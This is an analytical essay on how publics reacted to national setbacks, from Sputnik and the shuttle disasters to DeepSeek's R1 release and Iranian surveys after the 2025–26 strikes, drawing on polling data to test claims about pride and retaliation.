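Eisenhower's approval rating fell 20 points in the nine months before Sputnik and two points in the weeks around it. If Gallup polled about 1,500 people each time, a common sample size for national polls, two readings have to differ by about three and a half points before the difference is unlikely to be chance. None of the changes between September and early January was that large. American Heritage writes that his popularity had fallen to 50% by late 1957, but Gallup's lowest reading that year was 57%. TIME didn't blame Sputnik at the time either. It linked the 57% reading to Little Rock and later attributed the low point of spring 1958 to the recession.

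Eisenhower's approval rating in early 1958 also doesn't fit well with the idea that wounded pride was driving it. The Army launched an American satellite on 31 January, and Eisenhower told his staff not to make "too great a hullabaloo" about it. If Americans had rated him lower because their pride was hurt, his approval should have recovered then. Instead, it fell by four points and kept falling until April.

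Eisenhower's approval rating had been falling since the winter, and it might have recovered a little in October without Sputnik. A general question about the president's performance may also miss dissatisfaction with one part of it. Sputnik could have lowered his rating by two or three points, but the polls don't show the large drop that later accounts describe.

The episode that most resembles exposure came on 21 October, when *Aviation Week* revealed that American radar stations in Turkey had been tracking Soviet missile tests for two years. The government had known that Soviet missiles were advancing and had said little about it. Robert Hotz, the magazine's editor, was furious that the secret had been kept only from the people it most affected, and other papers took up the story. Approval was 58% in the poll that began on 7 November, a point higher than before the revelation.

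Anger over the secrecy took other forms. A House subcommittee under Congressman John Moss investigated the government's silence about missiles. Clifford Furnas, a former assistant secretary of defense, testified that more information would have given Americans more confidence. The Pentagon began to publish some of its test results and promised to invite the press to a satellite launch. The available evidence suggests that the administration lost some of its ability to keep secrets after its silence was exposed, but no measurable popularity. This was a mild test, because the administration had concealed intelligence about a rival, not damage to its own country.

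According to Payne (1994), in *Public opinion and external threats*, Eisenhower was much less worried than the public but altered many defense programs to meet what he took to be its demands, and he privately acknowledged that at least two-thirds of a spending supplement went to calming public fears. According to American Heritage, higher military spending meant cuts to urban development and hospitals. Within weeks of Sputnik's launch, Vice President Richard Nixon broke with the official line, telling a San Francisco audience that it would be a great mistake to brush the satellite off as a stunt. In 1958 Eisenhower signed the laws that created NASA and put federal money into school science and college loans.

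It isn't clear that voters had demanded any of this. Michael argued that leaders had taken their idea of public opinion from the newspapers, and Bauer described how easily leaders could make such a mistake. During the debate over trade law in 1953–55, polls showed a majority for freer trade, while 90% of the letters to Congress favored protection. Payne's finding that the public was more worried than Eisenhower is compatible with Michael's argument, because the public could have been more worried than a very calm president but much less worried than the senators criticizing him.

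Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic Senate majority leader, began planning an investigation of the missile program on the night of Sputnik's launch, according to one of his aides, and saw an issue that could help his party and himself. Gallup's approval figures give little support to Johnson and Kennedy's later belief that restraint had hurt Eisenhower. But a mistaken belief about political damage can change policy as much as a correct one, and the next leaders to face a setback may be as impressed by the story of Sputnik as Kennedy was.

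### DeepSeek and the market

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. The company claimed to have matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost, using less advanced chips. AI researchers noticed at once, and most other people noticed a week later. By 27 January DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American App Store, and technology shares were falling. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) reports that Nvidia, which makes the leading AI chips, lost roughly $590 billion in market value in one day. Investors had valued Nvidia on the assumption that progress in AI required enormous quantities of its best chips.

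The investor Marc Andreessen immediately called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment," and Trump said it should be a wake-up call for American industry. *DeepSeek* (Froman, 2025) collected reactions from fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations at the end of that week, when share prices had partly recovered. Some observers thought the reaction was excessive because DeepSeek might have used more computing power and money than it admitted. Academic researchers at a dinner on the day of the crash were excited because a cheaper method might let them compete again.

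Issues & Insights, an opinion site, and the polling firm TIPP conducted the first poll, questioning 1,478 adults online between 29 and 31 January. Issues & Insights' *A ‘Sputnik Moment’?* reported that 28% were very concerned and 32% somewhat concerned about China surpassing the United States in AI, while 28% were not very or not at all concerned. More Republicans than Democrats were concerned (68% to 58%). Asked whether the government should invest more in AI "to stay competitive with China", 54% said yes, and 30% said that current spending was enough or that the government should stay out.

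These figures show that a majority was worried, but not that DeepSeek caused the worry. The pollsters had no earlier results for the same questions, and they didn't ask whether respondents had heard of the company. The wording of the investment question also gave respondents a reason to say yes. When asked in the week of the crash which aspect of AI worried them most, 24% chose misinformation, 22% national security, 21% jobs and 16% privacy. Most people's main worry was therefore something other than national security, which is itself a broader concern than China's lead.

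A few months later RAND surveyed 2,000 adults on its nationally representative American Life Panel. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 37% rated the importance of American leadership in AI 10 out of 10, and 72% rated it at least 6. Ratings of concern about Chinese leadership were almost identical. After RAND controlled for sex, age and education, people who said they knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were neither more nor less worried about China. RAND's researchers concluded that worry about Chinese leadership comes from people's general view of China. If so, a Chinese breakthrough in batteries might have produced similar answers, and the polls are weak evidence about pride in AI specifically.

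DeepSeek's app was also popular with Americans. RAND notes that it became the most downloaded on both Apple's and Google's stores. Downloads may reflect only curiosity, and many people probably installed the app because of the alarming headlines. But if Americans had felt insulted by the Chinese success, one would expect some reluctance to use the app, and the download charts show no sign of that.

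### Did DeepSeek change any minds?

Measuring how public opinion changed after a rival's success requires a survey that was already running. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) describes one that has run every day since 18 April 2024. A computer recruits eleven American adults a day and asks how much they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". Jones converts the answers to a scale from −3 to +3.

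Support rose by about 0.41 points a year through January 2025. Jones estimated that the trend changed on 18 April 2025, with a standard error of 19 days, and that support then fell by nearly a point a year. The market crash came 81 days earlier, more than four standard errors away, so DeepSeek is unlikely to have caused the change. The pattern also does not look like mobilization. A Sputnik-style reaction should have made Americans keener to develop AI, but within three months of the crash they were becoming less keen.

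The survey could easily have missed a brief reaction, though. Jones fits two straight lines to two years of data, and a dip or jump that lasted a week would hardly affect either. The precision of Jones's comparison between men and women implies that individual answers have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. With eleven respondents a day, or 77 a week, the averages of two successive weeks would have to differ by about half a point to stand out from chance, which is more than the earlier trend would add in a year. The survey can therefore rule out a large and lasting change, but little else. It also asks about AI in general, so a respondent who wanted to beat China and feared for her job might not change her answer at all.

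Huynh and colleagues measured attention to DeepSeek on the social network Bluesky by counting posts that mentioned it. The posts came from tens of thousands of users whom other users had grouped by subject, from AI research to marine biology. Weekly mentions of DeepSeek peaked higher than those of any other model family they tracked between January 2025 and August 2026, then fell to a low level and never recovered.

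The groups closest to AI showed a small rise after the release on 20 January, but the others hardly changed until the market fell. Most people outside the field seem to have learned from share prices, app rankings and the press that something important had happened. In 1957, the public had also needed journalists to explain why Sputnik mattered.

Even at the peak, most users did not post about DeepSeek. Over 59 days, 21% of the general AI group mentioned it, compared with 10% of the computer scientists, 4% of the political scientists and 0.4% of the marine biologists. These users had joined a social network to discuss such subjects, so the figure for the whole population was probably lower.

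The researchers also modeled engagement as spreading like an infection. Users could start posting in response to the news or after seeing posts from accounts they followed. Activists for and against AI responded to the news itself almost identically, at about 110 times their usual rate, but among supporters the conversation spread more from user to user and lasted longer. The groups were small, with 349 and 588 accounts, and the method counts posts without distinguishing pride, worry or amusement. The results suggest that interest in a shock like this lasts longest among people who already care about the technology. If that holds for sabotage, a government might face a few days of general interest and a much longer dispute with a committed minority.

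### Comparing the two

Neither case gives good evidence that a rival's success demoralized a nation. The differences between the two cases help explain why the reactions took such different forms.

Two months after the launch, only 4% of Americans had seen either Soviet satellite, by an estimate that Michael quoted. Many more would have heard the signal on NBC, and almost everybody had read about it. Writers on Sputnik nevertheless often stress that people could see and hear it, which The Globalist calls "all-important" to its dramatic effect. Anyone with a phone could ask DeepSeek a question and see that it worked and that it was a chatbot much like the ones they already had. People could not test Sputnik this way, so they had to imagine more of what it could do, and they thought of bombs.

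DeepSeek's release in January 2025 did not make Americans fear an attack on their cities, as Sputnik had. The visible damage was financial and fell on shareholders. Analysts saw military uses for AI, but the path from a chatbot to a weapon is longer and less clear than the path from a satellite to a warhead, and no senator could announce that China now had the ultimate weapon. If fear of missiles kept Sputnik a political issue in the United States, the absence of a similar fear would explain why interest in DeepSeek faded so soon. Future AI may be more threatening, and a rival's system that could disable power grids would frighten people in a way that R1 didn't.

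Ownership affected who got the blame. The American satellite was a government project that Eisenhower had funded and could have hurried, and critics accused him of spending too little. The American models that DeepSeek matched belonged to private companies, and Trump had been in office for only a week, so he could present the Chinese success as a problem for industry. The closest thing to a government failure was the policy of restricting sales of advanced chips to China, which the previous administration had expanded. Rush Doshi, one of Froman's contributors, described one camp that thought DeepSeek had relied on advanced chips it couldn't publicly admit to having, so the controls still mattered, and another that thought it had overcome the restrictions through innovation. He thought the facts might eventually support tighter controls.

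That makes the policy consequences hard to compare. Sputnik led within a year to a space agency, an education law and a larger defense budget, and Eisenhower privately admitted that public fear drove some of the spending. After DeepSeek, the most conspicuous American project was Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in AI infrastructure, but Trump had announced it on 21 January, before the market fell. The White House's AI Action Plan followed in July and called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The administration had been talking about winning since its first week and might well have written that without DeepSeek. The public was receptive, judging by RAND's survey, although by then it was losing enthusiasm for AI itself.

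Neither Sputnik nor DeepSeek's success was an attack, so pollsters had no reason to ask Americans whether they wanted to punish anyone. Americans who were angry about Sputnik could demand rockets, better schools or a different president, and the polls recorded some support for the first two. The closest anyone came to finding an offense was a headline in *U.S. News & World Report*, quoted by American Heritage: "Did Russia Steal Satellite Secret from U.S.?" If Russia had stolen the secret, the public might have responded quite differently, but the 1957 polls don't show how.

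## Polls after a program's own failures: spaceflight accidents

On 6 December 1957, two months after Sputnik, the United States tried to launch its first satellite on live television. The Vanguard rocket rose about four feet, lost thrust, fell back onto its pad and exploded. The six-inch satellite flew clear of the fire but was too damaged to use again. According to NASA, the Smithsonian Institution now displays it in Washington. Newspapers called the launch "Flopnik" and "Kaputnik".

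The engineers had planned a simple test flight. According to *Vanguard TV-3*, Drew Ex Machina's history of the launch, some people advertised it as America's response to the Soviet satellites, which the Vanguard team badly wanted to avoid. Test rockets often blow up, and this one became a national humiliation largely because of the advertising. The *New York Herald Tribune*, quoted in Time, told people in Washington that they "should damn well keep quiet" until they had something in orbit.

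Americans had been looking for people at home to blame since Sputnik, before the Vanguard rocket exploded. Time's *Why It Failed to Live Up to Its Name* had already reported a joke that Project Vanguard should be renamed "Project Rearguard". Its account of who was to blame began with an earlier plan by Wernher von Braun, the German rocket engineer working for the US Army, to launch a five-pound satellite on a modified Army missile. Von Braun's team launched the first American satellite, Explorer 1, eight weeks after the Vanguard explosion.

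Pollsters seem not to have asked about the Vanguard explosion. The nearest measure is Eisenhower's approval rating, which was two points higher in early January than in November. Roger Launius, a former chief historian of NASA, nevertheless thinks the public mood worsened. In Scientific American's *Sputnik Moments* (2017), he describes the two Sputniks and the explosion as three strikes, after which "people are concerned", and says that Explorer 1 eased that concern. His account could fit the approval ratings if people worried about American rockets without blaming the president.

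### Flying again after Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle was NASA's reusable crewed spacecraft. *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, and *Columbia* broke up over Texas while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003. Each accident killed all seven people aboard. The *Challenger* crew included Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher NASA had chosen to teach from orbit.

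NASA had promoted the shuttle as a cheap and routine way to reach space, with more than 50 flights a year. Discover's *How the Challenger Disaster Changed NASA* claims that the country was already bored with spaceflight by January 1986. Still, 80 percent of adults wanted the shuttle program to continue in a *New York Times* and CBS News poll of 1,120 adults taken on the Friday and Saturday after the accident, according to NZPA's *American children remain fans of space projects*, a wire report from that weekend. The poll also included 224 children aged nine to seventeen. About a fifth of the children thought less of the program than before, but even they overwhelmingly wanted it to continue.

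In a poll on 7–10 March 1986, Gallup also found 80% in favor of continuing and 17% against. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported that 69% also wanted civilians on future flights, though a civilian had just died on one. The day after *Columbia* broke up, 82% wanted crewed shuttle flights to continue and 15% did not, according to Gallup's *Americans Want Space Shuttle Program to Go On* (2003). Gallup interviewed only 462 people that day, so the margin of error was plus or minus five percentage points. After both accidents, 38% had a great deal of confidence that NASA could prevent such accidents.

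Neither Gallup figure has an earlier reading to compare it with, but CBS News asked about the shuttle before and after the *Columbia* accident. Its *Poll: Continue Shuttle Program* reported that 72% of respondents thought the shuttle worth continuing in August 1999 and 75% on 5–6 February 2003, a difference well within sampling error. The accident seems not to have changed opinion on this question.

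In June 2005, 74% told Gallup that the shuttle should keep flying, eight points fewer than in 2003. But the interviewers no longer mentioned the seven dead astronauts, as they had after both accidents, so the two figures are not fully comparable. The CBS figures are a better comparison because both of its questions referred to costs and risks. Between 29 July and 2 August 2005, CBS found 59% for continuing, according to Gallup (2005), 16 points below its figure just after *Columbia*. The shuttle *Discovery* was then in orbit on the first flight since the accident. Insulating foam had broken off its fuel tank during launch, the same fault that had doomed *Columbia*, and NASA had suspended further flights. Public support was higher just after the fatal accident than after NASA had failed to fix its cause in two and a half years.

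### Disagreement about money

The polls on space spending after *Challenger* appear to contradict each other. On 29 and 30 January 1986, Gallup found that 19% of Americans wanted space spending reduced or ended, down from 28% two years earlier. CBS reports that in the same month 40% thought the country was spending too much on space exploration and 12% thought it was spending too little.

The difference in wording is unlikely to explain the 21-point gap between the Gallup and CBS polls in 1986. Gallup asked whether to reduce or end the spending, while CBS asked whether it was too high. People who thought the program cost too much may still have hesitated to tell an interviewer to cut it while the accident was all over television. But Gallup's interviewers first reminded people that all government spending comes out of their taxes, which should have produced more hostile answers than CBS's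 wording. In other years, the two pollsters' results differed by only three points. In the summer of 1999, 34% told Gallup to reduce or end the spending, and 37% told CBS that it was too high. In February 2003, with the interviews only days apart, the figures were 24% and 27%.

The dates may explain more of the gap. Gallup interviewed people on the two days after the accident, while CBS gives only the month. The CBS report describes the 40% as measured after the disaster, but if the interviews happened earlier in January, grief would account for much of the gap. The 40% does look like ordinary opinion from before the accident. *The New Demographics of Space* (Michaud, 1986) cites a survey series in which 39% wanted less spent on space in 1980. If CBS did ask after the accident, the order of its questions might matter. *New York Times* and CBS interviewers also asked people that week whether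 they would pay more tax for the shuttle, and people who had just thought about taxes might have been more likely to call the budget too large.

Gallup caused a similar problem in 2003 by changing the wording of its question. On 2 February it left out the reminder about taxes, and 16% wanted spending reduced or ended. On 7–9 February it restored the reminder, and the share was 24%, according to Gallup's *Support for Space Program Funding High by Historical Standards*. The 1999 poll, which found 34%, also included the reminder, so the drop after *Columbia* was about 10 points, not the 18 suggested by the first poll.

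In the table below, CBS asked whether the shuttle was worth continuing, and Gallup asked the other questions.

| Question | Before the accident | Days after it | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce or end space spending (*Challenger*) | 28% (early 1984) | 19% (29–30 January 1986) | 26% (July 1989) |
| Reduce or end space spending (*Columbia*) | 34% (December 1999) | 24% (7–9 February 2003) | 24% (August 2003) |
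| Shuttle worth continuing (*Columbia*) | 72% (August 1999) | 75% (5–6 February 2003) | 59% (July–August 2005) |
| NASA doing an excellent or good job (*Columbia*) | 53% (December 1999) | 82% (2 February 2003) | 50% (September 2003) |

The 82% for NASA is probably too high, because Gallup asked people that day to look "beyond the tragedy" when they rated the agency. Even so, the accidents did not turn the public against the program, and for a time fewer people wanted to cut its budget.

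### Pride and willingness to pay

Many of the people who supported the shuttle did not want to spend more on it. In the weekend poll after *Challenger*, 80% wanted the flights to continue, but only 46% said they would pay more tax if the program needed it. In February 2003, CBS found that 85% thought the space program contributed to the country's pride and patriotism. 54% thought it contributed a lot, but only 35% said the same about scientific advances. Only 23% thought the government was spending too little on the program.

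The split between liking the space program and objecting to its cost is much older than the shuttle. In *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, Launius (2003) collected polls going back to the 1960s and found that Americans had consistently liked NASA. In polls between 1978 and 1997, an average of 68% approved of the civilian space program. But during the 1960s, between 45% and 60% thought the government was spending too much on space. Only one poll, taken in July 1969 during the first Moon landing, found a majority (53%) who thought Apollo was worth its cost. Launius concludes that Americans tend to support programs in principle but oppose paying what they need.

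He also warns that answers about funding depend heavily on wording. In CNN's 2003 polling, for example, support for a new program to send astronauts to the Moon was 22 points lower when interviewers mentioned "spending billions of dollars" (Edwards-Levy, *Would you go to the moon?*, 2026).

Pride in the space program did not require much knowledge of it. In 1997 Americans guessed on average that NASA received 20% of the federal budget, when it received less than 1%. In August 2003, six months after *Columbia*, only 35% knew that an American astronaut was in space at the time, aboard the International Space Station. Michaud describes a similar pattern in research done for NASA in the early 1980s by Jon Miller, a researcher on public attitudes to science. Almost half of adults had little interest in space exploration and knew little about it. Most of this group still wanted the program to continue,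 but ranked it well below health care and education.

Many people can therefore be proud of a national program without being willing to sacrifice much for it. After an act of sabotage, pollsters might find that a proud public wanted to retaliate, but a question that didn't mention the drawbacks would probably exaggerate the demand. If support for a Moon program can drop by 22 points when an interviewer mentions money, support for a reprisal could drop at least as far when an interviewer mentions the risk of war.

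### Why support held up

Grief is the simplest explanation. In a Harris poll after the Challenger accident in 1986, 63% of Americans said they were deeply upset, and Gallup found 58% after the loss of Columbia in 2003. NASA failures in which nobody died had a different effect. In 1993 the agency lost contact with the Mars Observer probe and was still getting blurred pictures from the Hubble Space Telescope. Gallup's *Americans Express Confidence in NASA* (2005) links both problems to the agency's poor rating that September, when 43% called its work excellent or good, compared with 64% in May 1991. Astronauts repaired Hubble in early December, and by the middle of the month the rating had risen to 61%.

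Fatal accidents did not always protect public support for a program, though. A fire during a ground test in January 1967 killed three Apollo astronauts, and Michaud notes that the wish to do less in space grew rapidly in 1966 and 1967. The fire may not have been responsible, since the Vietnam War and cuts to NASA's budget, among other factors, came at the same time, but it did not raise support enough to offset them.

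Loyalty may have mattered as well as grief. Someone who wants a smaller space budget in an ordinary year may feel that cutting it just after an accident would be giving up on the people who died. Politicians' loyalty could also coincide with local interests. In June 1986 Congressman Robert Lagomarsino wrote that it would be "fool-hardy" to abandon the shuttle or its launch complex at Vandenberg, in California. He had offices nearby in Ventura and Santa Barbara. A year later, the Congressional Research Service analysts Humphlett and Smith (1987) wrote in *Space Policy* that Congress was paying more attention to space policy than at any time since Apollo began.

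An inquiry is a less likely cause of the rise in support. NASA investigated the Apollo fire itself, but after *Challenger* the White House appointed an outside commission, according to NASA's own history. The hearings exposed failures that could reasonably have infuriated the public. Engineers had known for years that hot gas was leaking past the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Six months before the launch, one of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order" (Michigan Public, 2026). But support had already reached 80% by the end of January 1986, and the commission didn't report until June. After *Columbia*, the investigators published their report in late August 2003, and NASA's rating in September was 50%, three points below its 1999 level. That inquiry may have prevented a deeper fall, but it evidently did not improve public opinion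 of the agency.

Every poll came after a president had promised that spaceflight would continue, so the polls cannot show how Americans would have answered if he had expressed doubts. Ronald Reagan told the country on the evening of the *Challenger* accident that there would be more shuttle flights, and George W. Bush said on the day *Columbia* broke up that the journey into space would go on.

People may also have expected accidents. After *Challenger*, 68% said that one had been bound to happen sooner or later, and after *Columbia*, 71% said they had thought there would be another. In an interview with WUSF (2011), however, Miller said that the loss of *Challenger* was such a shock because most people had thought it would never happen, and that the loss of *Columbia* was less shocking because they had learned otherwise. The polls don't disprove his account, because respondents described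 their expectations after the accidents, when it is easy for people to believe they had expected them.

To find out whether an accident changes people's minds, researchers would have to question the same people before and after it. Gallup and CBS drew a new sample each time, so support could have stayed at 80% even if many people had changed their minds in opposite directions. In September 1986, Miller won a $54,000 grant from the National Science Foundation to study the question more generally, under the title *The Impact of Major Technological Accidents on Public Attitudes Toward Science and Technology*.

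Later writers sometimes claim a stronger public reaction than the polls support. O'Hare writes in *The Challenger tragedy and the death of safe space* that the accident shook public trust in NASA. But in March 1986, 79% of poll respondents had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence that the agency could prevent another accident. About a fifth had little or none, and that share may have been smaller before Challenger.

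### Failures outside the United States

Elsewhere the record consists mostly of what officials said and did, with little polling to show what citizens thought.

India lost contact with the Chandrayaan-2 lander as it descended to the Moon in September 2019. Prime Minister Narendra Modi, who was watching in the control center in Bengaluru, spoke to the scientists on television the next morning and embraced K. Sivan, the head of the space agency, who was weeping. Indians on social media mostly responded with sympathy and pride. Many of them turned on Fawad Chaudhry, Pakistan's science minister, when he mocked the failure on Twitter, which suggests that people whose pride is hurt can quickly find a foreign target. The users who responded had chosen to post, and no survey shows how typical they were. India landed Chandrayaan-3 on the Moon in August 2023.

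Russia's Luna-25, the country's first lunar mission since 1976, crashed into the Moon a few days before that landing. The space agency, Roscosmos, announced the loss the next day, and its head, Yuri Borisov, said an engine had fired for 127 seconds instead of 84. He attributed the failure to the long break in lunar exploration, during which Russia had lost expertise, and said that the program must not stop again. Sputnik's critics in the United States had made the same argument, blaming neglect and calling for more spending.

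Even North Korea has admitted failures. In April 2012 it invited foreign journalists to see a rocket meant to put a satellite into orbit for the centenary of its founder, Kim Il Sung. The rocket broke up soon after launch, and state media acknowledged within hours that the satellite had not reached orbit. State media had claimed that earlier launches in 1998 and 2009 succeeded, though no foreign observer could confirm this. In 2023 the government twice admitted within hours that it had failed to launch a spy satellite, and both times it promised another attempt. It said a third launch, that November, succeeded. Outsiders can't measure how North Koreans reacted, but their rulers evidently believed it was safe to admit a failure if they also promised to try again.

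The Soviet government hid its failures for decades. Its N1 rocket, which was meant to carry cosmonauts to the Moon, failed on all four of its launches between 1969 and 1972. The second, in July 1969, destroyed its launch pad less than two weeks before Apollo 11 launched. Soviet officials let people believe that they had never been racing the Americans to the Moon, and the press did not report the true story until 1989. After a missile exploded at the launch site during preparations for a test in 1960, killing dozens of people, including Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the missile forces, the authorities announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash.

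Foreign governments were harder to deceive. American reconnaissance satellites photographed the N1's wrecked pad, but the US government kept the pictures secret for many years. Soviet citizens could not react to failures they had not heard of, so their government avoided any immediate backlash at home. By the time the press reported the failures, most of the officials who had run the program had retired or died.

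### When somebody is to blame

In 2003 Gallup asked whether terrorists might have destroyed *Columbia*, which had an Israeli astronaut on board and was lost less than 17 months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Only 12% thought terrorism was definitely or probably responsible, and 86% thought it was not, in line with what officials were saying. Most people would probably believe a government that passed off an attack as a malfunction, at least at first. Keeping them convinced would be harder in a country with an open inquiry. Texas Monthly's *Where NASA Went Wrong* says that for four months after *Challenger*, the press reported and analyzed every possible cause daily.

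The government would also have to accept the blame for a failure it didn't cause. If a foreign service secretly ruined an AI training run, nobody would die, so the public would probably react more as it did to the lost Mars probe than as it did to *Challenger*. NASA's rating fell by 21 points between May 1991 and September 1993. Some of that drop may reflect views on government spending, since the share of people who wanted space spending reduced or ended also rose, from 31% to 51%.

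The illustrative model of quiet and open responses omitted this damage, which leaders suffer as long as the sabotage stays hidden. Suppose it is f for each unit of pride, because people notice the failure of a celebrated program more. Each further unit of pride then adds pb + (1 − p)f to the damage from staying quiet, where p is the chance of exposure. With b = 10 and c = 4 as before, and f = 2, more pride shifts the balance towards an open response when p is above 0.25, compared with 0.4 when f is left out. Pride could therefore push a government towards disclosure even if it was fairly confident of keeping the secret.

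The shuttle polls are a poor guide to how the public would react to learning that a foreign state had caused the damage, because no respondent had to decide what to do to an attacker. Loyalty to the dead made Americans reluctant to cut the space budget, and it might also make them less willing to forgive a state that had killed people. Or the promise of another launch might satisfy them, in which case a leader could rebuild the program without retaliating.

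## Surveys in Iran after the attacks on its nuclear program

Unlike the Americans who mourned the shuttle crews, Iranians had a foreign attacker to punish after June 2025, and pollsters asked them how their government should respond.

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites and other targets on 13 June 2025, according to The Jakarta Post's *Iran Israel threshold war has rewritten nuclear escalation rules* (2025). Iran fired missiles at Israel, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites, including the underground enrichment plant at Fordow. The fighting stopped after twelve days. INSS (2025), an Israeli research institute, judged that the American strike had probably damaged Fordow severely, although it was unclear from public information how much of the plant's capacity survived. Large protests began in Iran at the end of December 2025, and the government killed and arrested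 many of the protesters. The United States and Israel attacked again at the end of February 2026 and killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. That war lasted 39 days. Trump announced a two-week ceasefire on 7 April, according to Dawn's *Poll finds Israelis believe Iran won Mideast war* (2026), and by late June Washington and Tehran had signed an agreement.

Both attacks were carried out openly, so it was clear who was responsible. Surveys taken afterwards can show how much Iranians minded the damage to a program their leaders had promoted for years. Because Iran also retaliated openly each time, the surveys cannot show how people would have judged a government that did nothing, but one of them includes a question about an earlier occasion when Iran held back.

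Two organizations supply most of the evidence, and their findings conflict. The Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland (CISSM), part of the University of Maryland, interviews Iranians by telephone. The Group for Analyzing and Measuring Attitudes in Iran (GAMAAN), a foundation in the Netherlands, surveys them online through software that people use to get around censorship.

### What people told telephone interviewers

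*Iranian Public Opinion Soon After the Twelve-Day War* (Gallagher, Mohseni and Ramsay, 2025) describes CISSM's interviews with about 1,000 adults between 13 September and 13 October 2025. Interviewers dialed random landline numbers in all 31 provinces and chose one adult at random in each household. With samples of this size, a difference of four percentage points or less between two waves could be due to chance.

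After the attacks, 73% of respondents called developing the nuclear program "very important", compared with 74% in March 2024. This question is the survey's closest measure of how much people valued the program. CISSM's *Iranian Public Opinion Soon after the Twelve-Day War*, the questionnaire that accompanies the report, gives earlier figures of 87% in December 2009, 84% in October 2014 and 75% in January 2018. The share had fallen well before the bombing, which hardly changed it.

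The missile program became more important to respondents after the attacks, but the nuclear program did not. The share who called the missile program very important rose from 74% in March 2024 to 81%, the highest in the series. Iranian missiles had hit Israel during the war, and 90% of respondents thought that this effort to punish the Israelis had been at least somewhat successful.

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities, 56% of respondents said Iran should expand its nuclear activities, 28% said it should rebuild them to the current level, 11% wanted to reduce them, and 3% wanted to stop altogether. When CISSM asked the same question about a hypothetical American attack in 2024, 80% favored expanding or rebuilding. (The 2024 survey is dated October in the report and March in the questionnaire.) The combined share therefore rose by about four points, but support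 for expansion fell from 63% to 56%, while support for only rebuilding rose from 17% to 28%. People seem to have been more willing to favor expansion when the attack was hypothetical.

The results from before and after the strikes are not fully comparable because the interviewers kept the phrase "current level" from the older version of the question. After the strikes, some people may have taken it to mean what remained of the program. Those people would have had to choose expansion to support restoring the old program, in which case the real drop in defiance was larger than seven points.

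The wish to rebuild fits Barnhart's finding that humiliated states spend on prestige, which they can do without retaliating. Iranians may also want a nuclear program for the simpler reason that two stronger powers have just bombed their country and they want protection.

For the first time in the series a slim majority, 51%, wanted Iran to develop both atomic bombs and nuclear power, while 43% wanted only power and 4% wanted neither. The share wanting both had been 36% in July 2022, 41% in March 2024 and 47% in October 2024, so 11 of the 15 points of the rise came before the June strikes. Gallagher and colleagues connect the rise to the war in Gaza and to the first direct exchanges of fire between Iran and Israel, in 2024. *A majority of Iranians now favor possessing nuclear weapons* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024) had reported a majority more than a year earlier and attributed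 it to the collapse of the 2015 nuclear deal, which the United States left in 2018. On this account, Iranians were enduring sanctions because of the program, and more of them wondered why they should do so without getting a weapon.

Pride seems to have played a small part in the change. Asadzade (2025), in *External Threat and Nuclear Preferences*, compared Iranians' answers from before and during the confrontation with Israel in April 2024 and asked supporters of nuclear weapons for their reasons in their own words. Strong support rose, and supporters cited security and deterrence more often, while they mentioned prestige, progress and national rights about as often as before. The study covers one brief crisis, and people may find it more respectable to mention safety than glory. The result resembles the American reaction to Sputnik, when fear of missiles outlasted any embarrassment about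 satellites. A government facing a frightened public can offer better air defenses or a secret weapons project without presenting either as revenge.

Support for the bomb was also conditional. CISSM described a proposed regional group whose members would renounce nuclear weapons, share enrichment facilities and inspect each other. The idea of joining appealed to 70% of all respondents and to 56% of those who wanted Iran to have the bomb.

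Khamenei had long held that Islam forbids nuclear weapons, and in 2014, 71% of survey respondents agreed. By 2025 only 47% did, although the official position had not changed. The people who wanted religion to have a lot of influence on policy were the most likely to reject that position. If the Supreme Leader couldn't persuade devout Iranians to keep accepting his teaching on nuclear weapons, a president's praise for a national AI program may not do much to increase public pride either.

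### How people judged restraint

On 26 October 2024 Israel struck Iran and destroyed some of its air defenses. Iran did not retaliate immediately, and the larger war began eight months later. CISSM's interviewers reminded people of these events and asked whether holding back was a mistake, because it made Iran look weak and invited a bigger attack, or the right decision, because it showed that Iran was not seeking war while Israel was clearly the aggressor. Fifty-five percent called it a mistake, and 42% called it the right decision.

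This question comes closer than any other in the survey to measuring how people judged a quiet response, but it doesn't come very close. Israel's strike was public, so Iran's response was quiet only in the sense that it didn't visibly retaliate. The strike damaged air defenses, which countries don't build as a source of national pride. People also answered with hindsight, knowing that a bigger attack had followed, and the critical option, one of two, offered an explanation for that attack. Even with these advantages, the critical option led by only 13 points. If CISSM had asked in November 2024, a majority might well have favored restraint.

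Respondents gave much harsher answers to a more general question. Asked to choose between punishing the perpetrators whenever there is evidence of a violation of Iranian territory and taking care that incidents do not grow into a bigger conflict, 79% chose punishment and 19% chose caution. The June war raised support for punishment to the highest level CISSM has recorded, but support was already high. It had been 77% in August 2019 and had not dropped below 71% since.

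Although interviewers asked the general question immediately before the one about October 2024, about a quarter of the sample evidently endorsed punishment in principle but not in that case. The cautious option in the general question mentions only the danger of a wider conflict, while the one about October 2024 adds that restraint exposed Israel as the aggressor, which gives people a reason to be proud of restraint. In the illustrative model, a story of this kind lowers *b*, the weight of pride in the penalty for inaction. The difference between 79% and 55% is in the direction that the model predicts, but it does not measure this effect because the questions differ in other ways.

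President Masoud Pezeshkian and Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi remained popular even though 55% of respondents thought the restraint had been a mistake. Pezeshkian had been president for about three months when Israel struck in October 2024, and 69% viewed him favorably that month. A year later, after the restraint and the war, 65% did, so at least a fifth of the sample must have both liked him and thought the restraint was a mistake. In both years, seven in ten thought he would be an honest and trustworthy president. Araghchi, who had been negotiating with Washington when the bombing began, rose from 57% to 62%.

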